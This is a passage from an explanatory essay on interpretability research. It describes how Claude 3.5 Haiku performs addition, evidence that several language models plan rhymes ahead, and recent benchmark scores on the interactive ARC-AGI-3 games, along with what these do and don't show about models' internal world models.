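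Anthropic's researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a simplified copy of the model out of features that people can interpret, and followed which features influenced which. One path estimated the size of the answer, treating the sum as something like 36 plus 60 and arriving at roughly 92. Another handled only the last digits, using a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" to get "ends in 5". Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. It had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, but to perform it in another way.

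These accounts are more compatible than their titles suggest. A neuron that responds to answers ending in 5 is one of Nikankin and colleagues' heuristics, and it also picks out one point on Kantamneni and Tegmark's circle of 10. The heuristics are local, but they work on a shared representation of numbers. Some are also quite general. Anthropic found that the feature for 6 plus 9 was active in other settings, such as predicting the year in a journal citation, whereas the A4 neuron in Othello-GPT applies to only one line of the Othello board.

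The tracing method relies on a simplified copy of the model that doesn't reproduce everything the model does, and the Anthropic team wrote that the method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. All these studies also concern short sums done in a single step, so they don't show how a model handles long sums when it writes out its working.

### Choosing a rhyme in advance

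Anthropic researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku, which produces one word at a time, often chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it. They had expected the model to improvise the line and look for a rhyme only at the end. When the first line of a couplet ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, which it then ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit", and when they inserted a feature for "green", it wrote one ending in "green".

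Planning a rhyme ahead counts against the view that a model merely adds one likely word after another, although a plan for a text is not a model of a situation. Models differ in whether they plan this way. *What's the plan?* (2026) describes a feature in Google's Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It is active on the last word of the first line and again at the line break, but not at the break after the second line, when no rhyme is due. Changing the activations at the first line break changes the rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B is active only on the rhyming word, and changing the activations at the line break doesn't change the rhyme.

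*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) tested Qwen-3 models and found that steering the rhyme features changed the final word in models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. The words before the rhyme also changed sometimes, but there was little sign of strong "backward planning", in which the model builds the line to fit the chosen word. Even the 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly only about 60% of the time.

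A probe alone would not settle whether a model plans ahead. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between places in a network where the coming rhyme can be decoded and places where swapping in activations from another couplet changes the rhyme. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) adds that information about a later word may be there only because it helps to predict the current one. After a line ending in "fright", for example, a night-time scene may already be likely, which would make "night" easy to predict without any plan. The edits to Claude and Gemma are harder to explain this way.

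### Unfamiliar games

The models in these studies are mostly small or a few years old, and the strongest current models are far more capable. ARC-AGI-3 tests models in interactive environments where a player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in *ARC-AGI-3* (March 2026), people could solve every environment and the best models scored under 1%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026), he reports 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 on the standard setup.

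These results refute the prediction that such models would fail wherever their training text gives them nothing to copy. Bender and Koller's octopus could chat but was helpless when faced with a new problem. A system limited to memorised correlations among tokens should be just as helpless in a game whose rules it has never seen, and more training of the same kind should hardly help. The rise from under 1% to 79% within eight months also makes it hard to treat the March scores as a sign of a permanent limit.

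Like the Othello results, these scores have little bearing on Bender and Koller's argument about meaning. Today's leading models also learn from more than the form of text, since their developers reward them for succeeding at tasks.

In *Why We Need World Models for AGI*, published in May 2026, Alaswad, Alrahhal and colleagues drew a more pessimistic conclusion from FLUX, a game they designed. Programs with direct access to the state of the game won about 79% of the time. Language models given only text won 11%, made illegal moves and lost track of the state. But the programs had also practised the game by trial and error, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from access to the state.

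High scores can't reveal the mechanism either. Astra's score rose by almost 30 points when only the setup changed, so its performance depends partly on what surrounds the network. A model that writes as it plays can also record where things are and which rules it has discovered, and read its notes on the next turn. Tang and colleagues cite several studies in which written intermediate steps let transformers overcome the limit imposed by their number of layers. The state of the game might then be in the notes, which many local rules keep up to date, or the activations might contain a full model of the game that makes notes unnecessary. None of the studies described here examined the activations of Astra or Fable 5.2 as they played.
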